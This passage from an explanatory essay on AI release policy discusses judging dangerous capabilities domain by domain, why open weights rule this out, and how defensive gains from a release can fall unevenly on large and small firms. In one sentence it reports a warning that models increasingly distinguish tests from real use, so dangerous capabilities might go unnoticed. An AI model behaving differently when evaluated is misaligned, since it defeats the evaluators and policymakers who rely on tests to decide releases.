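A developer that offers a model as a service with safeguards can partly avoid this problem by acting on each domain's verdict separately, as Anthropic does with the safeguards on Fable 5.2. Open weights don't allow this, because everyone who downloads them gets all the model's abilities at once. A developer should therefore be much more reluctant to publish weights based on a favorable verdict in one domain.

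Judging each domain separately also requires knowing which domains to test. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. They also note that policymakers risk adopting ineffective rules if they act too early and leaving society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Restricting access at first and widening it one domain at a time is a reasonable response, though people whose uses haven't been tested would have to wait.

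Critics of the claim that AI will favor defense also ask which defenders it will help. R Street, for example, complains that large firms get the best tools. Suppose that attackers break into 100 large firms and 100 small ones a year, and that after a release they break into 50 large firms and 130 small ones. The total falls from 200 to 180, so the release favors defense, but small firms are worse off. Some attackers may have turned to small firms because large ones became harder to attack.

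The verdict still has meaning despite this objection, but an assessor should report results for different groups of defenders as well as the total. In cryptography, the difference between groups could be large. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to protect their systems by mid-2027, while a small hospital may depend on equipment whose manufacturer has no update ready. Gidney worries that hardware companies in particular may not replace their encryption in time.
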